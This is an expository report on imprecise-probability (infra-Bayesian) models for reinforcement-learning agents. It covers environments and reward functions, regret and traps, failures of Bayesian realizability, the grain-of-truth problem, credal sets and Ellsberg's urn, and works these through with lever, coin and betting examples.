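# Imprecise-probability models of environments and reward functions for reinforcement-learning agents

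## What is a universe made of an environment and a reward function?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts repeatedly, observes the results, and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. The agent rarely knows at the start how the world will respond to its actions, and sometimes it doesn't know what earns reward either. In the usual theory, it uses a single probability distribution over the ways the world might be and picks the behaviour with the highest expected reward. Imprecise-probability models instead give the agent a set of distributions, for situations in which it has no good grounds for choosing one. The agent then usually maximises the reward it can guarantee across the whole set. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed with AI alignment in mind, combines this idea with the theory of what reinforcement learners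 can provably achieve.

An agent needs a precise description of the possibilities it is uncertain about, whether it holds one distribution or many. Kosoy's early papers use a "universe", which is a pair consisting of an environment, which describes what happens, and a reward function, which describes how good it is.

### Histories, policies and environments

In each round, the agent picks an action from a finite set A and then receives an observation from a finite set O. A history is a finite list of these action–observation pairs, which is empty before the first round.

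A policy, written π, is a rule that takes a history and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. An environment, written μ, takes a history together with the action just chosen and returns a probability for each possible next observation. Both rules can depend on the entire history. For example, a vending machine that jams on every seventh purchase is a valid environment, because the history contains the number of purchases so far.

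A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every history. To get it, multiply through the rounds:

P(a₁o₁…aₙoₙ) = π(a₁) · μ(o₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁o₁) · μ(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) · …

The π factors belong to the agent and the μ factors to the world, and changing the policy leaves the μ factors alone.

A reward function r assigns numbers between 0 and 1 to histories. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) defines a universe as a pair υ = (μ, r), where μ is an environment and r is a reward function with a value on every history that μ allows, meaning every history that some choice of actions could produce with positive probability. If a lever always pays out, the history "pulled the lever, got nothing" cannot occur, so r need not assign it a value. r may still be defined on such histories, which is convenient for pairing the same r with several environments.

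An endless run of the process produces an infinite history x. Write xₙ for its first n rounds. The utility of x is a weighted average of the rewards along the way:

U(x) = Σ γⁿ r(xₙ) / Σ γⁿ, with n running from 0 to infinity.

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Dividing by Σ γⁿ, which equals 1/(1 − γ), keeps U between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the first 459 rounds carry 99 percent of the weight. As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes more patient. Kosoy often writes γ = e^(−1/t), where t is roughly the number of rounds the agent looks ahead. The expected utility of a policy π in a universe υ, written EU(π, υ), is the average of U over all infinite histories, weighted by their probabilities under π and μ.

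The discount keeps the total finite and ensures that a best policy exists. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example of the problem without a discount. The agent's only reward is 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first presses a button. It should press at some point, but pressing one step later is always slightly better, so no policy is best. With γ below 1, rewards in the distant future barely affect the total, so the agent no longer gains by postponing the press indefinitely.

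### A machine with two levers

Suppose a machine has two levers. The left one gives a coin with probability 0.5 and the right one with probability 0.8, whatever happened before. The agent gets two pulls. There are four histories of length one: left and a coin (0.5), left and nothing (0.5), right and a coin (0.8), and right and nothing (0.2). The number in brackets is the environment's factor, which is the probability of the observation given the action. There are sixteen histories of length two, and the factor for each is the product of the factors for its two pulls. In the table, the rows show the first pull and the columns show the second.

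| | left, coin | left, nothing | right, coin | right, nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **left, coin** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| **left, nothing** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| **right, coin** | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| **right, nothing** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The sixteen entries add up to 4 rather than 1 because they do not yet account for a policy. There are four possible sequences of two actions, and the entries for each sequence add up to 1.

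The policy "always right" pulls the right lever twice. The policy "switch" pulls the left lever first, then pulls it again if it got a coin or pulls the right lever if it got nothing. The first pull yields a coin with probability 0.8 under "always right" and 0.5 under "switch". After two pulls, "always right" gives positive probability only to the four histories in the lower right corner (0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04). "Switch" gives positive probability only to left-coin-left-coin (0.25), left-coin-left-nothing (0.25), left-nothing-right-coin (0.40) and left-nothing-right-nothing (0.10).

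Let r be 1 if the latest pull gave a coin and 0 otherwise, and let γ = 1/2. We can drop the reward of the empty history because it is the same for every policy. With only two pulls, the weights are 2/3 for the first and 1/3 for the second. Two coins therefore have utility 1, a coin followed by nothing has utility 2/3, and nothing followed by a coin has utility 1/3. The expected utility of "Always right" is 0.64 + 0.16 · 2/3 + 0.16 · 1/3 = 0.80, and that of "Switch" is 0.25 + 0.25 · 2/3 + 0.40 · 1/3 = 0.55.

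### From histories to states

Rules that depend on whole histories are very general but rather unwieldy. Most reinforcement-learning theory uses a simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP). A finite MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a rule T(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of moving to state s′ from state s after action a, and a reward R(s) for each state. Some definitions let the reward depend on the action too, but this adds no generality, because the action can always be included in the state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the path to the current state.

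Kosoy connects the two descriptions with a state function S, which sorts histories into states. A universe (μ, r) realises an MDP if, for every history h that μ allows:

- the probability that the next observation leads to a history in state s′, after action a, is exactly T(s′ | S(h), a);
- the reward r(h) is exactly R(S(h)).

For the lever machine and the coin-counting reward, two states are enough: "the last pull gave a coin" and "it did not". The empty history belongs to the second state. From either state, the left lever leads to the first state with probability 0.5 and the right lever with probability 0.8. R is 1 in the first state and 0 in the second.

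The same environment can give rise to quite different MDPs, because the choice of states depends on the reward function as well as on the environment. Suppose an inspector uses the same machine and the inspector's reward is 1 once both levers have been pulled. The state now has to record which levers the inspector has tried, and it no longer needs to record whether the last pull gave a coin. There are therefore four states (none, left only, right only, both), and the transitions between them involve no chance.

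Both conditions hold trivially if the state is the entire history, but the set of states is then infinite. Most theorems about learning in MDPs require a finite set, so a state function must discard some information about the history for those theorems to apply.

### What separating the two parts buys

The inspector example shows the main advantage, which is that the same table of sixteen probabilities works for different reward functions. "Always right" is worth 0.80 to somebody who wants coins but 0 to the inspector, because it never pulls the left lever. "Switch" is worth 1/6 to the inspector, because with probability 0.5 the first pull fails and the second completes the test. The machine's owner, who gets reward 1 whenever a pull pays nothing, also prefers "switch", which is worth 0.45 to the owner, compared with 0.20 for "always right".

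The separation also lets an agent know the reward function without knowing the environment, or the reverse. A gambler knows that coins are good but doesn't know the machine's odds. The engineer who built the machine knows the odds but may not know whether the next customer is a gambler or an inspector. Kosoy's 2017 theorem on learning covers the gambler's case, with a finite list of universes that share a single reward function r and differ only in the environment μ.

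Much of the literature uses the word "environment" to include the reward. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, maximises expected reward under a mixture of all computable environments weighted by their simplicity. In this tradition, the agent receives the reward from outside as part of what it perceives. In the current version, stated in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), a percept is an observation together with a reward, and an environment returns probabilities for percepts. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explicitly defines the environment as the dynamics and the reward function combined, which corresponds to a universe in this report.

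A universe is easily turned into an environment of the AIXI kind, which emits the number r(h) along with each observation. We can translate in the other direction by treating the number as part of the observation and having r return the latest one. However, putting the reward in the percept can change what the agent knows. For example, an agent may be unsure whether it works for the gambler or the owner. If the reward function is separate, the coins come out with the same probabilities in both cases, so the agent can never find out by watching them, whereas it finds out on the first pull if the percept includes the reward. The AIXI format has no natural place for rewards that the agent cannot observe.

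Wyeth and Hutter make the same point within the AIXI tradition. They note that standard AIXI models only agents that maximise an external reward signal, and that for AI alignment one may want a utility function that a user can specify separately. Their generalised AIXI takes any continuous utility function on histories, and its environments need only produce observations, so it is close to the pair (μ, r).

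*Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2021) compares four versions of reinforcement learning that differ only in whether agents, environments, both, or neither may use chance. It asks when one can convert agents from one version to another without changing which agents do better than others, and proves that its criterion for this fails between certain deterministic and stochastic versions. The paper does not vary where the reward is placed, but its result is a reason for some care with choices of format that seem minor.

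### Regret and learnability

To say how well a policy does in a universe, one needs something to compare it with. The ordinary benchmark is the best policy for that very universe, the one an agent would follow if it knew μ and r from the start. The regret of π in υ is the shortfall:

Reg(π, υ) = max over π′ of EU(π′, υ) − EU(π, υ).

In the coin-counting universe with two pulls, "always right" is the best policy, so "switch" has regret 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25.

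An agent that does not know the universe will nearly always have some regret, because learning takes time. We can hope that this regret becomes negligible for a patient agent. A class of universes is *learnable* if there is a family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, whose regret goes to 0 in every universe of the class as γ goes to 1. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the equivalent idea for undiscounted rewards, which is that total regret should grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

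Suppose an agent that wants coins has either the lever machine, now with unlimited pulls, or its mirror image, in which the left lever pays with probability 0.8 and the right with 0.5. The agent does not know which machine it has. It can pull each lever k times, then always pull whichever lever paid more. Each pull of the worse lever loses 0.3 of a coin on average, and no single round has weight above 1 − γ, so the test loses at most 0.3k(1 − γ). By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the worse lever pays at least as often as the better one during the test is at most e^(−0.045k). If that happens, the resulting loss is at most 0.3.

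Let k be about 1/√(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9999 that means 100 test pulls of each lever, and the regret is below 0.007 on either machine. With γ = 0.999999 it means 1,000 test pulls, and the regret is about 0.0003. The pair of machines is learnable. The number of test pulls has to grow with the agent's patience, since a test of fixed length leaves a fixed chance of being wrong for ever. (Cleverer policies for problems of this sort, known as multi-armed bandits, keep testing now and then and do not need to know γ.)

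### Traps

The argument relied on the fact that a wrong pull of a machine costs a fraction of a coin and changes nothing else. Kosoy gives a small example where this fails. The agent starts in a good state with reward 1 and stays there as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a bad state with reward 0 and can never leave. In a second environment, a and b are swapped.

The agent sees nothing before its first action that distinguishes the two environments, so it takes action a first with the same probability p in both. In the first environment it ruins itself immediately with probability 1 − p, so its regret relative to the best policy is at least γ(1 − p). In the second its regret is at least γp. The two regrets add up to at least γ, so one of them is at least γ/2 however patient the agent is and whatever it does later, which means the pair is not learnable.

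A state like the bad one is a *trap*. Once the agent is in it, regret cannot shrink to 0, and in the undiscounted version regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In an MDP, let V⁰(s) be the best achievable utility from state s in the limit of infinite patience, as γ goes to 1, and let Q⁰(s, a) be the same when the agent must first take action a. An action leads into a trap if Q⁰(s, a) is less than V⁰(s). On the lever machine, both levers have Q⁰ = 0.8, because the effect of one poor pull vanishes in the long run. In Kosoy's first environment, action a has Q⁰ = 1 and action b has Q⁰ = 0, so b leads into a trap.

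A class can contain a trap and still be learnable. If it contains only the first environment, the policy "always take a" has no regret, and any class with a single universe is learnable for the same reason. Two environments would also be learnable together if the agent could safely read a label identifying its environment. Learning fails when an action is fatal in one universe and necessary in another, and the agent has no harmless way to tell them apart beforehand. Very broad classes always contain such pairs. Adding universes to a class never makes it easier to learn, so the class of all computable universes, which contains both of Kosoy's, is also unlearnable.

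According to Kosoy, most guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid the problem in one of two ways. Some assume that there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes, and either return the agent to the starting state after each one or judge each episode only by what was still possible when it began. If episodes are judged that way, falling into a trap counts against the agent once, and later episodes take the trap as given. Algorithms designed to do well by that standard in sufficiently general classes of environments enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. That may be fine in a simulator, but Kosoy gives spacecraft and surgery as examples where it is not.

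Some guarantees from the AIXI tradition also overlook losses from irreversible mistakes. Kim and Lee prove that their agent is "strong asymptotically ε-optimal", meaning that in the long run its expected future reward comes within ε of the best possible *from the history it has reached*. An agent in Kosoy's bad state meets this standard, since every policy gets 0 from there. Regret measured from the first round counts the reward lost by entering that state, and it seems the more relevant measure for an agent that gets only one attempt.

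Knowledge that the agent has before it acts can help. Kosoy proposes letting the agent hand some decisions to an advisor who avoids traps, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) similarly has the agent consult a mentor in unfamiliar states. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replaces the mentor with the option to abstain. A cautious agent then achieves sublinear regret if its inputs are independent draws from one distribution. But if every input is far from anything familiar, the agent cannot explore safely, and sublinear regret is again impossible.

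## When does a single probability distribution over universes work, and when does it fail?

In the usual theory, an agent maximises expected utility under one probability distribution over universes. There is a strong case for this agent, called the precise agent. Savage's theorem derives its decision rule from conditions on rational preference, and a theorem of Kosoy's shows that it learns whenever learning is possible. Problems arise when the true universe is not among those the distribution covers.

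### Savage's theorem

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage started from preferences and derived probabilities from them. A person faces a set of possible states of the world and chooses between acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each state. For a reinforcement learner, the acts are policies and the outcomes are histories. A state settles which universe is the real one and how every chance event in it would turn out. Savage's axioms require, in outline, that:

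- the person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive;
- if two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, the preference between them does not depend on what those shared outcomes are (the sure-thing principle);
- the person ranks outcomes the same way in every state;
- the person's view of which of two events is the better one to bet on does not change with the prize;
- the person is not indifferent between all outcomes;
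- one can divide the states into events so small that changing an act on any one of them never reverses a strict preference.

A seventh axiom deals with acts that have infinitely many outcomes. If the preferences satisfy all seven, there is exactly one probability distribution P over states, and one utility function u (up to the choice of zero and unit), such that the person prefers act f to act g exactly when

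Σ P(s) u(f(s)) > Σ P(s) u(g(s)).

One can reject an axiom, and the best-known reason to reject the sure-thing principle is Ellsberg's urn, which the next section describes. But even if someone accepts all seven axioms, the theorem puts no condition on which distribution they have, so they can satisfy every axiom and still give probability 0 to the truth.

### Why Bayes-optimal agents learn

By Kosoy's theorem, if a countable class of universes is learnable and a prior gives every universe in the class positive probability, then the policy that maximises expected utility under that prior also learns the class. Regret is measured, as before, against the best policy for the true universe.

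The proof starts with a small ε and a finite set of universes that together hold all but ε of the prior probability. Once the agent is patient enough, the policy that learns the class has regret at most ε in each of these universes. In the others, its regret is at most 1 because utilities lie between 0 and 1. Its average regret under the prior is therefore at most 2ε. The Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest average regret, so its average is also at most 2ε. Since regret is never negative, the Bayes-optimal policy's regret in a universe υ with prior probability ζ(υ) is at most 2ε/ζ(υ), which goes to 0 as ε does.

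Dividing by ζ(υ) can make the regret bound much larger when ζ(υ) is small. On the two lever machines of the previous section, the longer test had a regret of about 0.0003, so an equally patient Bayes-optimal agent that starts with even odds on the two machines has a regret of at most about 0.0006 on either. If it starts with 1 percent probability on the mirror-image machine, the bound for that machine rises to 0.03.

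For prediction alone, the class need not be learnable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a Bayesian's predictions converge to the true probabilities if the class contains the truth, even in a world that keeps changing. They converge only for what happens under the agent's own policy, so an agent can predict its own future very well and still be wrong about the effects of an action it never takes.

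### Two coins and a pattern

Both results assume realizability, meaning that the true universe has positive prior probability. A small example shows why this assumption matters. An agent guesses coin tosses and earns 1 for each correct guess. It is sure that the tosses are independent and that the coin lands heads with probability either 0.3 or 0.7. In fact, the tosses alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads.

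Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin by 7/3, and each tail multiplies them by 3/7. After every even number of tosses the agent is back at its prior, whether it has seen two tosses or two million. Suppose the prior probability of the 0.7 coin is 0.4:

| Toss | Probability of the 0.7 coin | Predicted chance of heads | Guess | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.46 | tails | heads |
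| 2 | 0.61 | 0.54 | heads | tails |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.46 | tails | heads |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.54 | heads | tails |

The agent always guesses wrong but expects to be right about 54 percent of the time. Always guessing heads would earn half of the available reward. The same happens with any prior between 0.3 and 0.5 on the 0.7 coin.

Misspecification is sometimes much milder than this. An agent that starts with all biases equally likely settles on a probability of 1/2 for heads, which is the best any model with independent tosses can do here. But if the runs double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails), at the end of each long run the agent assigns a probability of about 2/3 to the side that never comes up in the next run.

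The natural Bayesian reply is to use a richer prior. Suppose the two-coin agent puts one millionth of its prior on "the tosses alternate, starting with heads". Each head–tail pair has probability 0.21 under either coin and 1 under the new hypothesis, so the new hypothesis becomes more likely than not after 18 alternating tosses and exceeds 99 percent after 24. Hierarchical priors do this more systematically, by spreading probability over families of models and then over the members of each family. AIXI, which uses a mixture of all computable environments, takes this approach about as far as it can go.

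### Why the truth may still be missing

AIXI is not computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI need not be in its hypothesis class. Practical agents face a similar problem. adamShimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, points out that a learner is part of the world it tries to model, and so is smaller than that world. The hypotheses it can evaluate in a reasonable time are therefore unlikely to include the true one. Knowing the true hypothesis would not help if working out its predictions took too much computation.

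This argument needs some care, because a learner can sometimes identify a process that it could never simulate. For example, if a box either computes some enormously hard function or always prints 0, a single 1 rules out the second possibility. But an agent also needs predictions to plan with, and its prior must already include the hypothesis that the box computes that function.

An agent can contain a complete model of itself, contrary to a common claim, because a standard construction in computability theory gives a program access to its own full source code. The difficulty is in running the model, since an agent that simulates itself to find out what it will do must also simulate the simulation, and so on without end. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the same regress for two players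 who each run the other's program.

Other agents are probably the most important case where a single distribution can fail. According to Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, realizability works only when the agent is more expressive than its environment. It can fail when two agents run similar source code, or when one can predict the other. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) adds humans and institutions to the actors that may anticipate an agent's actions.

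### The grain-of-truth problem

Game theorists have studied this difficulty since the 1990s. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies that the others actually use (a "grain of truth"). Near such an equilibrium, nobody can gain much by changing only their own strategy. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a reasonably broad class of strategies that contains a best response for any player who believes the others use strategies from the class.

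Narrow classes are easy to find. One example in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is the class of strategies that cooperate until some round t, or until either player defects if that happens earlier, and defect from then on. Whatever a player believes about the opponent's t, some strategy in this class is a best response.

Broad classes run into a contradiction, which is easiest to see in matching pennies, where Alice wins if the two coins match and Bob wins if they differ. If Bob can predict Alice's coin he wins every round. Alice's best response is then to show the other side, which makes Bob's prediction wrong. John Nachbar proved general versions of this in 1997 and 2005. In games of this kind, no class of strategies can meet all of the following conditions:

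- the players learn to predict each other;
- the class is closed under simple changes, such as renaming the actions;
- for every randomising strategy, the class also contains a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the randomising one gives at least some fixed probability;
- each player always has a nearly best response within the class.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle in 2001. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. Adding a tiny random amount to each payoff makes the probability of such a tie zero, so neither player randomises. Then either they fail to predict each other or at least one misses a chance to exploit a predictable opponent.

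*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gets around these results with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions such as "does this program output heads with probability greater than p?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. For example, a program could ask whether it outputs heads with probability greater than 1/2, then output tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs heads with probability exactly 1/2, so neither answer is wrong.

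The class of all environments that a program can compute with this oracle contains its own Bayes-optimal agents. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that a Bayesian agent over this class has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power. But in an unknown environment, the agent may still keep playing suboptimally, for instance because its prior makes exploration look too dangerous. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein therefore turned to Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Agents that do this converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

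Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, which concerns Bayesian players in a known repeated game. They supply that proof. Nachbar's theorem does not apply to their class of strategies because the class fails the theorem's condition about deterministic strategies. One strategy in the class uses the oracle to randomise so that every deterministic strategy in the class at some point takes an action to which that strategy gives probability zero. Foster and Young's argument does not apply because the class is countable, which rules out changing the payoffs by arbitrary real numbers. Some reflective oracles are also limit-computable, so a program can approximate their answers more and more closely but can never determine how close it is.

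So a consistent set of mutual beliefs exists, which was far from obvious after Nachbar. It is much less clear that real agents could have such beliefs, because all the players must use the *same* oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues themselves find this assumption hard to justify. Kosoy and Pathak still consider finding a general and natural class an open problem.

### Betting against a predictor

The thought experiment "Dutch-booking Bayesians" presents the problem as a bet. A Dutch book is a set of bets that look acceptable one at a time but together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits Frank Ramsey with the argument that people whose degrees of belief violate the probability axioms are vulnerable to one. The victim in the thought experiment, however, obeys the axioms.

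Bob, a Bayesian, considers two yes–no questions and gives "yes" a probability of 1/2 for each, independently. Omega knows the answers, can predict Bob's reply to each question, and chooses which one to ask. Bob can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. He wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. Since he assumes that his reply has no influence on the truth, he values the bet at 0.5 · 1.10 − 0.5 · 1 = $0.05 and accepts. But Omega asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one, so Bob wins only if he would have been right on both, which has probability 1/4. His actual expected value is 0.25 · 1.10 − 0.75 · 1 = −$0.475.

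As long as Bob treats the truth as independent of his reply, no single distribution will make him decline to bet, however elaborate his beliefs about how Omega picks the question. After hearing the question, he must give either "yes" or "no" a probability of at least 1/2, so one of the two bets always looks worth at least five cents.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, instead considers every joint distribution over the answers and Omega's choice that is consistent with even odds on the answers, and she values each option by its lowest expected payoff across them. Suppose she would say yes to both questions. Under one of her distributions, Omega asks B when only A is true and asks A otherwise, and her expected payoff is −$0.475. Every fixed pair of replies has a negative expected payoff under at least one of her distributions, whereas declining is worth 0, so she declines.

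This is a Dutch book only in a loose sense, because Bob loses on average rather than for certain, and he loses to someone who knows the answers. With ten questions instead of two, his loss would be nearly certain, since he would win only one round in 1,024. Ingrid can do better than decline by tossing a coin after she hears the question and letting it decide her answer. She is then right with probability 1/2 under every distribution in her set, so her worst-case expected gain is five cents. Declining is best only if Omega can also foresee the coin toss, in which case her set must include distributions where Omega's choice depends on the toss.

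Bob can learn if the game repeats with new questions, but he needs a hypothesis under which he loses three bets in four whatever he says. This hypothesis is an ordinary environment, because an observation may depend on the action before it. Each loss multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by 1.5, and each win halves them. If Bob initially gives it a probability of 1 percent and considers only the next bet, he stops betting once its probability passes 9.5 percent. That takes about 18 rounds and costs him roughly $8.50.

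Bob fails because of his assumption about causes, which nothing in his prior can correct. A single distribution can represent the situation, but only if Bob takes seriously a world in which the truth seems to depend on what he says. A later section covers Newcomb's problem, which also involves this kind of predictor.

### Agnostic guarantees

Instead of enlarging the class of hypotheses, one can ask for a guarantee that does not depend on it. An agnostic learner has a class Π of policies and tries to do nearly as well as the best of them, with no assumption that the world fits any model. Write V(π) for the expected total reward of policy π. The learner must return, with high probability, a policy π̂ such that

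V(π̂) ≥ max over π in Π of V(π) − ε.

If the policy class in the alternating-coin example consists of "always heads" and "always tails", an agnostic learner would earn about half the reward, whereas the Bayesian with the 0.4 prior earned nothing. The agnostic learner would still miss the alternating pattern, because neither policy uses it.

The theory of such guarantees is essentially complete for classification. An agnostic learner exists exactly when the class has finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs its members can label in every possible way. In *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Li (2025) asks whether reinforcement learning can have a comparable theory, and the results so far are rather discouraging.

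Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, consider episodes of H steps with A actions and S states. They start from a known lower bound: for some policy classes, the number of samples that any algorithm needs is at least proportional to

min(Aᴴ, |Π|, SA) / ε².

Each term in the minimum corresponds to a method that roughly achieves it. The learner can try every policy in Π, learn the whole table of states and actions, or act at random and judge each policy by the episodes that happen to agree with it. The last method takes about Aᴴ episodes, because only about one random episode in Aᴴ agrees with a given policy. None of these methods is practical for a robot with a camera. A neural network can represent too many policies to try each one, and there are too many possible images to learn the whole table. Even with only two actions and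 50 steps, Aᴴ is more than 10¹⁵.

Some policy classes can be learned with far fewer episodes than this bound suggests. For example, if each policy in Π takes action 1 in exactly one state and action 0 everywhere else, a number of episodes polynomial in H is enough, regardless of the number of states. Jia and colleagues explain the difference with the spanning capacity of Π, which is the largest number of state–action pairs that policies in Π can reach at any one step in the worst-case deterministic environment. If the learner can query a simulator at any state and action, a small spanning capacity is necessary and sufficient for efficient learning, up to factors polynomial in H and logarithmic in |Π|.

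A learner that can only act and watch what happens is worse off. Jia and colleagues construct a class with small spanning capacity for which such a learner needs more than polynomially many samples, though they also give an efficient algorithm for classes with some additional structure. Li proves that, even with a simulator, any agnostic learner needs exponentially many samples in the horizon in some environments whose states are easy to cover. Kosoy and Pathak conclude that agnostic reinforcement learning is usually statistically intractable. These guarantees are also episodic, so they don't protect against lasting traps.

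Kosoy and Pathak favour a compromise. They still assume that the class contains a true hypothesis, but they let each hypothesis describe only part of the environment. For the alternating coin, "every odd toss lands heads" is a true hypothesis of this kind. It leaves the even tosses open, yet an agent that knows this hypothesis can guarantee at least half of the reward. The learner is then compared with someone who knows the true partial hypothesis, and the benchmark is the reward that person could guarantee. This is a lower standard than the reward of someone who knows the whole sequence.

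## How does a set of probability distributions represent a belief?

The hypothesis "every odd toss lands heads" is compatible with many probability distributions, because it does not constrain the even tosses. An agent that accepts this hypothesis and knows nothing else has no reason to prefer one of these distributions to another. Its uncertainty about the even tosses is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. Imprecise probability theory represents the agent's belief as the set of all compatible distributions.

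A *credal set* is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. The agent believes whatever holds under every distribution in the set. Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities* uses the example of snow in London. If every distribution makes snow more probable on New Year's Day than on Midsummer's Day, the agent considers snow more probable on New Year's Day. If the distributions disagree, there is no fact about which day the agent considers more likely to have snow.

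### Sets of coins

Suppose a box holds two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.3 and one with probability 0.7. A stranger takes out a coin and tosses it once, and the agent has no idea how the stranger chooses. If the stranger rolls a die and takes the 0.7 coin only on a six, the probability of heads is (1/6) · 0.7 + (5/6) · 0.3, or about 0.37. Other ways of choosing give every value between 0.3 and 0.7, so the agent's set should include them all. Such a set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members.

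A closed set contains its own limits. The set of coins that land heads with probability greater than 0.3 is not closed, and no coin in it has the lowest probability of heads. Closing the set adds the coin with probability exactly 0.3, which ensures that a worst case exists. The addition makes little practical difference, since no finite number of tosses could reliably distinguish that coin from one with a probability just above 0.3.

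Convexity can be a problem when there are several tosses. If the stranger chooses between the two coins with equal probability and then tosses the chosen coin twice, the probability of two heads is 0.5 · 0.09 + 0.5 · 0.49 = 0.29. A coin with probability 0.5 of heads would give 0.25. The two tosses in the mixture are not independent, because the first is evidence about which coin the stranger took. So an agent that is sure the tosses are independent, but unsure of the bias, cannot express exactly that belief with a convex set. This makes no difference to an agent that uses the maximin rule, because averaging distributions never makes the worst case worse.

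### Lower expectations

Let f be a quantity whose value f(ω) depends on the outcome ω, such as the utility of a history. Its lower expectation under a credal set C is

L(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(ω) f(ω).

The upper expectation is the corresponding maximum, which equals −L(−f). The lower and upper probabilities of an event are the lower and upper expectations of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. For one toss of a coin from the stranger's box, heads and tails each have lower probability 0.3 and upper probability 0.7.

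The expected value of f under a weighted average of p and q lies between its expected values under p and under q. The expected value therefore always reaches its minimum at a corner of the set, meaning a distribution that is not a weighted average of others in the set. For the box, checking the two coins is enough.

A bet on heads and a bet on tails each have a lower expectation of 0.3. Someone who holds both bets gets 1 for certain, which is more than 0.3 + 0.3. In general,

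L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g).

To see why, take the distribution p that is worst for f + g. Under p, the expected value of f is at least L(f) and that of g is at least L(g), so their sum, L(f + g), is at least L(f) + L(g). This property is called *superadditivity*. The inequality is strict when no single distribution is worst for both f and g, because each bet then partly offsets the other's losses. If C contains only one distribution, L is the ordinary expectation under that distribution, which is additive, so the precise agent is a special case.

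*Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) lists three properties that characterise a lower expectation L on any collection of quantities closed under addition and scaling. L(f) is at least the smallest value of f, multiplying f by a positive number multiplies L(f) by the same number, and L(f + g) is at least L(f) + L(g). Any L with these properties is the lower expectation of some set of distributions, and exactly one such set is closed and convex.

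Lower and upper probabilities alone carry less information than the set of distributions. In Walley's example, a football fan judges that the home team is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. The distributions that satisfy these judgements form a triangle. At one corner, a win and a draw each have probability 1/2 and a loss is impossible. At another, a win has probability 1/2, and a draw and a loss have 1/4 each. At the last corner, all three results are equally likely. Over this set, a bet that pays 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw has a lower expectation of 0. Suppose the fan records only the range for each result, which is 1/3 to 1/2 for a win, 1/4 to 1/2 for a draw, and 0 to 1/3 for a loss. These ranges also allow probabilities of 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss, which violate the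 judgement that a win is at least as likely as a draw and give the same bet an expected value of −1/6.

### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known argument for using sets comes from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ball, and a winning bet on its color pays $100. The urn could contain any number of black balls from 0 to 60, which gives 61 possible distributions over the color drawn. The credal set consists of all weighted averages of these distributions, so red has probability 1/3, black has some probability b between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has probability 2/3 − b.

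| The bet wins on | Lower probability | Upper probability | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 | $33 |
| black | 0 | 2/3 | $0 |
| red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 | $33 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | $67 |

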